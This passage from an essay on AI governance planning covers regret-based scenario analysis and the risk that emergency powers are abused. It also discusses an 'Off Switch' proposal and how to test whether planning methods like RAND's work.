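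The regret example shows how easily planners can miss this. Suppose the hedged plan includes an emergency power, and add a third scenario in which AI causes no crisis but a president uses the power against opponents. In that scenario, the specialised plan loses 10 and the hedged plan loses 100. The hedged plan's largest regret is now 90, against 60 for the specialised plan, so the rule now selects the specialised plan. A planner who leaves out the third scenario will still think the hedged plan is safer.

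A government without emergency powers written for AI can still use other powers, however. Two months after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls, which weren't designed for the purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A power written for AI emergencies could have a published threshold, a time limit and quick court review. It would be an improvement only if it replaced the improvised powers, because otherwise officials could choose whichever had the fewest limits. Winter and Bullock suggest a different protection, which is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

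The Off Switch raises the same worry on a larger scale, because whoever controls the means to stop all advanced AI work could exempt their own work. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium even in the scenario they favour.

### Evidence that the methods work

Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Following one plan for years would not prove it either, unless somebody ran a competing plan alongside it. They propose a milder test, whether planners find the method useful, and say it passes. Army planners had used it for doctrine and personnel, and others were considering it. This is weak evidence, because people can find a method useful even if it only makes them feel prepared.

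Shell's hedges worked, but a company whose hedges failed would be less likely to appear in a book on planning. The Thames plan is better evidence because its reviews led to new dates before any disaster forced a change. The reviews also revealed the Agency's mistake about lead times. But we can't compare the results with how London would have done under a fixed plan.

Exercises could come closer to the test that Dewar and colleagues describe. Two teams would get the same budget and write plans for the same danger, one using RAND's method and the other planning for the most likely scenario. Other people would then choose a crisis that neither team had seen, and judges who didn't know which method each team had used would score the results. Governments already run exercises like Cygnus, so the extra cost would be small. The organisers would need to run many exercises, including some in which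 the most likely scenario happens, because a surprise in every exercise would favour the method that prepares for surprises.
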